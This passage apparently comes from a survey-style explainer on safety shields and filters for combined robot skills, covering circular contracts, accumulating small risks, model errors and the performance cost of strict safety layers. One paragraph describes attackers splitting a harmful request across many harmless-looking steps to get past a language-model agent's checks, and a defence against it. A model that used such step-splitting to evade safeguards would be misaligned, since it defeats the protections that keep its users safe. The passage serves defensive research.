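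Skills that run at the same time may depend on each other's guarantees. Suppose a walking skill keeps the body steady if the arm moves gently, and an arm skill moves gently if the body is steady. This circular contract works if both guarantees hold at the start and each skill maintains its own for one more step whenever both have held so far, because then neither guarantee can be the first to fail. The 2026 study uses circular contracts to coordinate agents that each have their own shield.

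Learned skills rarely come with such guarantees. A skill that passes 1,000 tests has a measured success rate, but the tests don't show which conditions its success depended on. It might depend on the height of a camera or the grip of a carpet without anyone noticing. Even hand-built controllers can rest on incomplete assumptions, as they did in Burridge and colleagues' juggling robot.

One answer is to write the contract before training. In *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2023) turn each contract into a reward and train each component separately under its assumptions about the others. They then combine the components' chances of success into a lower bound on the whole system's chance of success. This provides usable guarantees for new skills, but not for existing ones.

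### Small risks that add up

A shield that blocks every action with any chance of harm may block almost everything, so some shields allow actions with a small risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual limits on the risk of each step don't limit the total risk. It also proves that no shield can always enforce a limit on total risk without interfering with some safe policies.

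Here is a version of their counterexample with two skills. A lift takes a robot to the left or right corridor with equal chance. Each corridor has a shortcut with a 10% risk of collision, and the risk limit is 5% per trip. Skill 1 takes only the left shortcut and skill 2 only the right, so each has a 5% risk. A combined skill that takes the shortcut in either corridor has a 10% risk.

The shield's only input is the corridor the robot is in. If it doesn't restrict either source skill, it has to allow both shortcuts, so it also allows the combined skill. To enforce the limit, it must restrict at least one skill that was safe by itself. Heck and colleagues present shields that allow one safe set of policies and block the rest, but building a permissive shield can require a large record of past situations and actions.

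Language-model agents face a similar problem when an attacker spreads a harmful request over many harmless-looking steps. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) presents a defence that takes the earlier steps into account. The defence was set up on 55 file-handling tasks and tested in eight other settings, such as databases and shopping sites. With the defence, attacks succeeded at most 13.3% of the time in any setting, compared with overall rates of 41.0% to 63.4% for unprotected agents.

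### Unnamed hazards and wrong models

A layer that prevents collisions won't stop a robot from pouring coffee over a laptop. Learned filters can cover dangers that are hard to express as a formula. But Nakamura and colleagues' filter protects only against outcomes that its model can predict, so its training data had to include spills. Adding a new kind of failure usually means redesigning or retraining the filter. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) explores filters that accept new safety rules in ordinary language.

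The guarantee also no longer holds if the model is wrong. Alshiekh and colleagues' shields are no longer guaranteed to ensure safety once the environment does something the model excludes. Nakamura and colleagues' filter still worked when they changed the colour of the bag, but it failed to prevent spills from two of three bags of another brand, which were stiffer.

A shield can allow for uncertainty about its model. The shield in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) starts with wide bounds on unknown quantities and blocks many actions, then allows more of them as measurements narrow the bounds. Its guarantee still allows a small risk of failure in each run, and these risks add up. At 0.1% per run, the guarantee allows up to a 50% chance of at least one failure over 500 runs.

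### The cost to performance

A strict layer can prevent harm by preventing the task. In a simulated test, Nakamura and colleagues asked a robot to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. They compared their filter with a safety critic based on Srinivasan and colleagues' method, over 50 runs each:

| Safety layer | Lifted safely | Knocked a block over | Didn't finish |
|---|---|---|---|
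| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Critic, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Nakamura and colleagues' filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Tightening the critic's threshold prevented few accidents and left most tasks unfinished, so the loss in task completion depends heavily on the rule that triggers the safety layer.

Old skills may be especially prone to this loss. If a delivery skill keeps steering the robot toward a doorway that the layer blocks as too narrow, the robot may stand there indefinitely. The layer can also push the robot into states that the skill has never had to handle. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) avoids needless interventions by training each skill with the filter it will run with. Doing this for an existing skill library would require further training, which recombining skills was supposed to avoid.
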